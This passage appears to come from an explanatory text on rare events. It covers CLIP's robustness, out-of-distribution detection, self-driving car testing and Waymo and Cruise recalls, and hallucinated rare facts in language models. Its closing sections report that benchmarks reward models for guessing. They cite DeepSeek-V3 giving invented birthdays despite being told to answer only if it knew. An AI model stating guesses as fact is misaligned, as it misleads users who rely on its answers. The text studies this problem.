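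Neither changing the text phrases nor training with several contrastive losses on ImageNet explained CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the robustness came almost entirely from more diverse training images. Their experiments support the claim that the images mattered, but the researchers did not vary diversity on its own. A large web collection might help because models learn better features from varied images, or because it already contains the kinds of image in the test sets.

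### Removing images that resemble the test

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation by retraining CLIP on LAION, a public collection of web images. One of their test sets, ImageNet-Sketch, has black-and-white sketches of objects from ImageNet's classes. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of these sketches in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified about 35% of the sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a near-duplicate.

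To remove this advantage, the researchers measured how closely each test sketch resembled the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images and left CLIP's training data no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet's.

Removing close copies of the test images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on the sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on the trend for models trained on ImageNet, a model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%. The close copies therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

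However, deleting the images most similar to each test sketch does not delete all sketches. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the remaining data might still include thousands of sketches of cats, chairs and bicycles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), written by some of the same researchers, estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier experiment's most heavily pruned dataset, or more than ten million, were renditions such as drawings, paintings and clip art.

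For the new experiment, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train a classifier that separates photographs from renditions. They set it to be strict, so that about 98% of the images it accepted as photographs really were photographs. This gave them a training set of 57 million photographs. They also removed photographs from the tests that were supposed to contain only renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images of different kinds and measured its average accuracy on the cleaned tests:

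| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP was less than half as accurate on renditions when its training data contained none. The missing renditions probably caused the loss. The filter that removed them had also removed many ambiguous images, such as collages, but replacing 13 million photographs with renditions restored the accuracy without putting the ambiguous images back.

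The two experiments are compatible. CLIP does not need to train on a sketch that resembles the test sketch, but it does much better if it has trained on other sketches. To recognize a sketch of a dog, it may be combining what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketches from sketches of other things, though the 2023 study did not settle this.

CLIP learned something about renditions from photographs. Its 17.8% accuracy is far above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But adding photographs did not close the gap. At every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs were about 40% as accurate on most rendition tests as models trained on random web images.

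These experiments used one fairly small network design and mostly one kind of shift, so they do not show how strongly larger models depend on having seen a setting before. But much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new settings came from training data that already included them. Such data helps people whose unusual inputs are common on the web, but it helps less with infrared photographs from a particular camera or scans from a new hospital machine.

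Adapting a pretrained model to a task can also undo part of its gain in robustness. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that effective robustness falls almost steadily as a pretrained model is trained further on a narrower dataset.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier could pass an unfamiliar input to a person instead of misclassifying it. This requires detecting that the input is unfamiliar, a task researchers call out-of-distribution detection.

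The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs is the maximum-softmax baseline, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced in 2016. A classifier converts its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If the largest probability is below a threshold, say 70%, the system defers to a person. This method needs no extra training, and classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

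But the probabilities compare only the classes the model was trained on. A classifier with two classes, cow and deer, might give a clear photograph of a cow a score of 5 for cow and 1 for deer, which makes "cow" 98% probable. It might give a photograph of a tractor −5 for cow and −9 for deer. Both scores are low, but they still differ by 4, so "cow" is again 98% probable and the system would accept the tractor as a cow. Some later methods use the scores themselves, which would separate these two cases.

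In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that in several general situations, no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. The problem is hard because a detector usually trains only on familiar inputs, and the unfamiliar ones could be almost anything.

Suppose that 10% of a system's familiar photographs show fog, and that half of the inputs it will receive in use are unfamiliar. The detector should accept foggy photographs if none of the unfamiliar inputs show fog, but reject them if all do, because ten out of eleven foggy photographs will then be unfamiliar. The training data are the same in both cases, so the detector will treat fog the same way in both and must be wrong in one of them, however many training photographs it has.

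*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable. If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs and R is the error rate, then

lowest R overall = (1 − π) × lowest R on familiar inputs + π × lowest R on unfamiliar inputs

In other words, one detector must do as well as possible on both groups at once. No detector can do this when all the unfamiliar inputs are foggy. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But the best single detector rejects all foggy pictures, including the familiar ones, so its overall error rate is 5%.

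Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, observe that detection still works reasonably well in practice and call the existing theory highly pessimistic. Part of the pessimism comes from requiring a fixed number of training examples to be enough for every problem of a given type. They show that if the number may depend on the particular problem, detection becomes learnable in several cases where it otherwise is not.

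The fog example applies most to unfamiliar inputs that look much like the training data. Telling animal photographs from scanned documents is easy, so a detector tested only on such pairs will score well. It is much harder to notice that an animal in a blurred night photograph is a horse when the training set contained thousands of cows and very few horses.

Deferring to a person also takes reviewers' time, and more of that time goes to familiar inputs when unfamiliar ones are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. If 100 out of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, it will flag 90 of them along with 990 familiar ones. Only about 8% of the 1,080 inputs a person has to check will be unfamiliar, and the detector will still miss ten. A hospital may be able to have a doctor review that many scans by the end of the day, but a moving car has to respond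 to an unfamiliar object immediately.

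## Self-driving cars and rare road events

Engineers built cars that could handle ordinary roads many years before any company could run a driverless taxi service. Much of the work in between went into handling events that a human driver might encounter once a year or once in a lifetime.

### From desert races to taxis

In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could complete a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got much further than seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six finished a course of mock city streets with other traffic. Google started its self-driving project, which became the company Waymo, in 2009.

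After such quick progress, people in the industry began to name dates:

| Forecast | Year made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will be using self-driving cars within five years | 2012 | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford: a car with no steering wheel will be carrying paying passengers in large numbers in 2021 | 2016 | Argo AI, the company developing Ford's driving system, closed in 2022 |
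| Elon Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | 2019 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Brin's forecast came true three years late and in one metropolitan area. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a driver eleven years after the forecast. Its service then grew much faster, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Many of its rivals gave up. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test cars with a driver on board, down from a peak of 58.

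Rare events help explain why good demonstrations of self-driving cars led to bad forecasts. A 50-mile demonstration shows how a car handles things that come up every few miles. A fleet of taxis also has to handle things that come up once in a million miles, and a developer can't learn much about those from a demonstration. Expensive sensors also contributed to the delays, and some companies ran out of money.

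### How many miles a test needs

Suppose that deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). If a car completes n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

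The 275 million miles are also enough only if there are no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far longer, because the relative error on a count of N deaths is about 1.96/√N, which falls to 20% only when N reaches 96. At the human rate, the same fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years before recording 96 deaths.

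One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected that the fleet could be larger than 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is correct, but those cars would already be on public roads, so people would take the risk before the evidence was available. Another contributor also thought the 100-car calculation unrealistic, because design checks and simulations give developers some confidence before the first mile, and road testing adds to it.

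The formula also assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test, but developers keep changing the software. A new release can have faults that the old one lacked, as happened at Waymo in 2025, so miles driven with earlier releases are weaker evidence about the current one.

### The curse of rarity

Dangerous moments are so rare in driving data that even a huge dataset contains little information about them. Training, like testing, therefore requires a great deal of data. Liu and Feng named this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), which *Nature Communications* published in 2024.

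Suppose that one moment of driving in a million calls for an emergency swerve, and that each training step averages over 10,000 moments. About 99 steps in 100 will include no swerve, so the program learns nothing about swerving from them. In the remaining step, the swerve makes up one ten-thousandth of the average, which is a hundred times its true share. More data in the same proportions helps only slowly.

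Feng, Liu and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, using a score for its actions. Their version deletes the uneventful moments from the training record and joins the dangerous ones together, so the program learns only from moments when a crash was possible. They used it to train the vehicles around the car under test to cut in or brake at times that would expose the car's weaknesses. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while feeding simulated traffic to its software. The method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

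A test with unusually aggressive traffic will produce too many crashes, so the result needs a correction. Suppose that in real traffic another driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, and that the car crashes in 1% of those cases. That is one crash per million encounters, and a developer would need 100 million encounters to see a hundred crashes. If the simulated drivers cut in dangerously in one encounter out of ten, a hundred crashes take only 100,000 encounters. Dangerous cut-ins are now 1,000 times too common, so each crash counts as 1/1,000 of a crash:

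estimated crash rate = 100 × (1/1,000) / 100,000 = 1 in a million

This method gives the same answer with a thousandth of the driving. But the correction uses the real frequency of dangerous cut-ins, which someone has to measure. If the correction assumes one in 10,000 and the true figure is one in 2,000, the estimate will be too low by a factor of five. The method also cannot find a crash that the simulator cannot produce, such as one on a flooded road when the simulator has no water.

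### Where simulated scenes come from

The simplest source of simulated rare events is a recording of a real drive. A developer can alter a recorded near miss so that the pedestrian steps out half a second later or the road is wet. Ten values for each of four factors give 10,000 versions of one recorded event. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that crash prediction must learn from crashes that did not happen, because real crashes are so few.

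A second approach lets simulated cars learn by driving among one another, as programs learned chess and Go by playing against themselves. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies this self-play to systems that drive directly from camera images. Self-play can produce many awkward encounters without anyone having to list them, although simulated drivers may develop habits that real ones don't have.

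The third source is a learned world model, a network trained on driving video that generates new video one step at a time. The British company Wayve trained one called GAIA-1 on 4,700 hours of driving in London. A developer can give it opening frames, a written description and the car's steering and speed, and it predicts what the camera would see next. The developer can easily request fog, a fallen tree or a vehicle swerving into the lane.

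World models, however, have the same long-tail problem as the cars. A model trained on thousands of hours of dry road and a few minutes of flooding may generate water that looks right but is the wrong depth, or cars that float or stall unrealistically. A driving system trained on such scenes could learn the wrong response. Developers can check simulated rain against plenty of real rain, but they have few recordings of the rare events they most need to simulate.

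### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car steered right and braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. Its actions after the collision led to a recall, which Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes.

After any collision, the software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over while the pedestrian was on the ground in front of it. The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator.

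A collision rarely leaves a person lying directly in front of the car, and in this case the car's normal response made the situation worse. Cruise changed its collision-detection software so that the car would have remained stationary in the same situation. It also spent three weeks searching old driving records and running simulations to find out how often the problem could recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A developer who tests for 10 million miles has a 90% chance of never seeing an event that occurs once every 100 million miles.

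Cruise paused its driverless fleet on October 26, 2023. California withdrew the company's permits to run cars without a driver, and NHTSA later penalized it for two crash reports that left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The collision and the incomplete reports together ended Waymo's main competition in San Francisco, though it is hard to separate their effects.

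### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped correctly and then drove on while children could still have been crossing.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a software release dated August 20. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, so it could calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way and move the car to clear the road. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo distributed a fix that gave staying still for a school bus precedence over getting out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault.

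Self-driving cars continued to pass school buses after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils and sent the company's remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

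So the same violation had two causes, a software fault and an error in a person's answer, and fixing the software did not address the other. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the original fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

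### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways without a driver in November 2025, in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane.

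According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second explanation is plausible because a system that has learned to move away from a slow truck may treat a gap between cones as a way out. Waymo stopped freeway service, improved the software's recognition of construction zones, changed its priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. It resumed freeway driving on June 25.

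The problem returned in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report in Tiền Phong based on the recall filings, counts eight cars that entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. Three more did so on November 9, after Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could go. On November 11, California barred Waymo from its freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo was still working on a remedy on November 20, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

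Construction zones are common, but each has its own arrangement of cones, signs, patrol cars, workers and old lane markings, and the number of possible arrangements is enormous. A fix for the arrangements that caused earlier failures may not work on new ones.

Another recall in November 2026 followed a crash in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car recognised the officer's signal and stopped, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. The software did not keep the command in force while the officer was out of sight, so when the junction looked clear, the car drove on without a new signal and hit another vehicle.

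Better recognition alone would not have prevented this collision or the first school-bus fault. The software had identified the bus and the officer, and the car had stopped for both. The errors came from how the software used that information over the next few seconds. The image classifiers in earlier sections only had to name what was in a picture, so their test scores do not measure this kind of failure.

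### Remote staff and restricted areas

Companies can let a stationary car request advice from a person, as the Austin car did, instead of making the car handle every rare event itself. This is much like a classifier passing an unfamiliar input to a human reviewer. It is useful when the car can safely wait, but less so at freeway speed, when the car may be among the cones before anyone has looked at the picture.

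Rare events can also affect many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and so many asked at once that the answers were delayed. A company with only enough staff for an ordinary day will have too few during a blackout. In April 2026 California adopted new standards for remote staff and let emergency officials declare areas that driverless cars must leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

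Companies can avoid some rare events by restricting where and when their cars drive. Waymo's cars operate without human supervision only in places and conditions the company has approved. It can withdraw that approval in hours, while a change to the software may take weeks.

Waymo restricted where its cars could drive after a flood in San Antonio. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross but only slowed the car instead of stopping it. The flood swept the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later (WSOC-TV, *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads*, 2026). On the day of the accident, Waymo stopped its cars from using faster roads at times and places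 with a high risk of flooding, as an interim measure while it developed a permanent fix.

Such limits reduce the danger, but they don't help the car judge water better, and they make the service less useful. They also depend on someone predicting where the danger will be. Weather forecasts give some warning of floods, and road authorities publish planned construction, but no map shows where the police will slow traffic in the next ten minutes. On November 6, 2026, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

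### What the crash rates show

Despite these failures, driverless cars crash less often than human drivers in the best available comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published an independent comparison in July 2026, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

The main difficulty was that companies report nearly every scrape, while about half of all crashes between human drivers go unreported. The researchers removed duplicates from the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, along with incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads. They judged that a person would normally have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. These cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate for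 human drivers in the same places.

Chance alone could move a count of 64 by about a quarter, which would put the true reduction between 59% and 75%. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall.

IIHS chose the study's method but relied on mileage figures that Waymo provides voluntarily. No other company does this, so outsiders can't calculate how often driverless cars from Zoox or Tesla crash per mile. The study also covers only the period before Waymo began offering freeway rides.

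Waymo's own figures cover more driving, about 221 million miles without a driver by March 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have been over that distance, or 47 fewer. That works out to about 3 such crashes, compared with 50 for human drivers. Because the count is so low, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, still a large improvement. However, company researchers chose the human benchmark, and it covers only surface streets.

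The same miles are too few to settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have a 9% chance of having none. Common types of crash are frequent enough to compare. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles that found 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. Rare types, such as crashes involving a pedestrian already on the ground after another collision, have too few cases for such a comparison.

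Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. The reported closed-lane incidents and the school-bus fault caused no collisions, so they didn't raise Waymo's crash rate, but they were serious because a construction worker or a child could have been in the way. The number of crashes can also rise as a fleet grows, even if the rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, although its crash rate per million miles was falling.

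Even a fault that causes injuries can have little effect on the average. Suppose Waymo's cars had a hidden fault like Cruise's, and it seriously injured someone once every 100 million miles. Over 221 million miles, it would add about two crashes to the three that the company's figures imply. The reduction in serious crashes would then be 90% instead of 94%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Waymo says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, and at that rate the fault would seriously injure someone about twice a year.

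## Rare facts in large language models

A company training a language model can download much of the data it needs, whereas a self-driving company has to send out cars to record rare events. The public web mentions minor villages, local court cases and the birthdays of obscure people. By 2022, developers were training their largest models on hundreds of billions of tokens, which included some evidence about a huge number of rare things. The models were still far less accurate on facts that the web seldom mentions.

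Training on more text does not eliminate rare facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that in Zipf distributions, the share of facts that appear exactly once often stays constant as the dataset grows. A larger collection of web pages repeats some facts that previously appeared once but also adds new facts that appear only once, much as more training data gave Weiss's rule learner new small rules.

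### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a question depends on how much its training text covers the answer. They used a program to tag the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

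Counting documents that contain both names matters because many documents about Dante do not mention his birthplace. When the name in a question and the name in its answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either name alone did not predict accuracy.

The count is still rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information but not enough, and 40% did not help.

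The largest model in the main tests was BLOOM-176B, with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 25% with about ten relevant training documents to over 55% with 10,000, or roughly ten points for every tenfold increase.

Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had already done poorly on those. This is good evidence that having more relevant documents makes a model more accurate, but the experiment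 only removed text, so it does not show how much new text a model would need to learn a rare fact.

Adding another source of web text may not help much, because a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in others. In a comparison of five text collections, the rank correlations between the document counts for each question were between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean the same order).

They also asked how large a model would have to be. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of BLOOM models rose by a steady amount each time the number of parameters grew by a fixed factor. Extending that line to human accuracy gives a model with more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵, for competitive accuracy.)

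This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, since the largest BLOOM model was only about 300 times the size of the smallest. Extending the line also means assuming that later models would use their parameters and training text no better than BLOOM did. The line shows how slowly accuracy on rare facts rose with size in one family of models from 2022, but it is a poor forecast for models trained differently.

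### Obscure people, films and places

Common sets of trivia questions mostly cover well-known subjects. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set with many more questions about obscure subjects. They drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into about 14,000 questions, such as who directed a given film. They measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views, as a stand-in for how often people discuss it on the web.

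| Model | All questions | 4,000 least popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 20 billion parameters | 25% | 16% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 35% | 19% |

GPT-3 was ten points more accurate overall but only three points more accurate on the least popular subjects. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. A person's country can often be guessed from their name, and when asked for the colour of something, models tended to give a common answer such as red.

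Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models were considerably better on rare facts, while Mallen and colleagues found little improvement. The two studies may have measured different parts of the tail. A fact with 50 relevant documents counted as rare in the first study, but many of the least popular subjects in PopQA may have had far fewer.

The next generation of models showed the same pattern. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 was less accurate on less popular subjects and least accurate on obscure ones. Even for popular subjects, it answered only 48% of general questions correctly. These scores are for models from 2022 and 2023, and later models may be much more accurate at every level of popularity.

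### "Let It Wag!"

Models that connect images with text have a similar problem. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 such models, including versions of CLIP, and 4,029 concepts taken from the tests used to evaluate them. They counted a training example towards a concept only if the concept appeared in both the image and its caption, since captions often describe something other than what the image shows. In one collection of Flickr photographs, 36% of the images shared none of the studied concepts with their captions.

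Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its count n:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n)

If b is 10 points, going from 100 to 1,000 images of a concept adds ten points and takes 900 more images. The next ten points take 9,000 more, and the ten after that take 90,000, so steady gains require exponentially more examples.

The pattern remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained only on synthetic images and captions. But the researchers compared different concepts rather than adding images of one concept and retraining. Common concepts may also be easier to recognise, so the formula may not predict exactly how adding images of a rare concept would affect recognition.

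More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues picked 290 of the rarest, including wormsnakes, eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 130,000 images spread evenly across them. All 40 CLIP models they tested did much worse on it than on ImageNet, in some cases by around 20 percentage points. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since some of the concepts are species that are easy to confuse with their relatives.

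Better models narrowed the gap. Among the larger ones, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on "Let It Wag!", so the weakness on rare concepts may not be permanent.

### Why a model invents birthdays

A language model that lacks a fact will often state something plausible but false, which researchers call a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala argue that a model trained to match its training text must hallucinate about certain facts at a predictable rate, even if every sentence in that text is true.

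Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. These make up 20% of the statements, so by the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of new birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text.

When a base model, which has been through pretraining only, produces birthday statements, the ones it has seen should make up just 80% of them. To match real text, it has to give about 20% of its probability to other birthdays. It has no evidence about those dates, so each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and about 19.95% of its statements are false.

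The number of singletons is only a way to estimate how many other birthdays are missing. The model may have memorised every singleton and get them all right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, their bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

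Here s is the share of training examples that are singletons, E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For birthdays E is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 7.7% with a million training examples and at least 18.9% with a billion. They also proved that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to s, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

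### What the argument assumes

Calibration here concerns the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. If those answers receive 80% of the model's total probability, they should also make up 80% of real text. A model that minimises the usual training loss tends to be calibrated in this sense, because if the two shares differed, scaling the probabilities up or down would lower the loss. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

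The bound also assumes that facts are arbitrary, meaning that the answer to one question gives no help with any other. This assumption fits birthdays well but nationality less well, since a model can often guess a person's nationality from their name. It does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules. The bound further assumes that the training data contain no false statements, that each fact has only one wording, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training data. These conditions make the problem easier than it is in practice, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the conditions fail.

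The original version also had to assume that no unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the others. *Innovation* (2026) examines the bound without another of that version's regularity conditions. The error term then grows with the size of the training set, and once the set is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements, the bound guarantees nothing.

Invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, but this argument mostly does not explain them. Kalai and Vempala observe that a published article usually appears in several places, such as the author's web page and other papers' reference lists. Few articles are therefore singletons, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since a model has to store much more than article titles.

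### Saying "I don't know"

Hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers only what it can with a database of known answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated to real text, where people seldom write that they don't know something. Developers can train a base model in this direction after pretraining, but this makes it less calibrated.

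In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It guessed anyway, giving three different wrong dates. They also asked three chatbots, running GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama 4 model, for the title of his dissertation without web search. None gave the right title or year. These anecdotes about one person are weak evidence of the models' overall error rates. The dissertation question is also a less useful test now that a widely read paper has printed the answer.

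They argue that models guess because tests reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so an answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of

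p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of about −9. A model that accurately estimates its uncertainty will then score higher by abstaining.

Abstaining prevents false statements but does not supply the missing fact. A person who asks about an obscure disease may be safer with "I don't know" than with an invented answer, but they still have to look elsewhere.

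### How models lose rare facts

A model can also get a fact wrong even when that fact is in its training data. In their 2026 survey, Badhe and colleagues describe causes at every stage, from processing the text to selecting the words of an answer.

Models read text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare name may be split into several. The survey cites research in which unnatural splits led models to misunderstand their input. Splitting can also hide a word's spelling. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that receives "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and correctly counted one. More computation while answering can therefore make up for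 some of what tokenisation hides.

Badhe and colleagues argue that a rare fact produces only a few, noisy updates during pretraining, and that later updates from common text easily overwrite them. They also argue that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another, and that this interference affects rare features most. A model that has not stored a fact can still lower its loss by predicting a common answer, which fits the PopQA result that models often answered "red". The experiments on document counts support the link between frequency and accuracy, but they do not show which of these mechanisms causes it.

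The survey cites Kandpal and colleagues for its claim that gains from scale concentrate on frequent facts, but PopQA supports that claim more directly.

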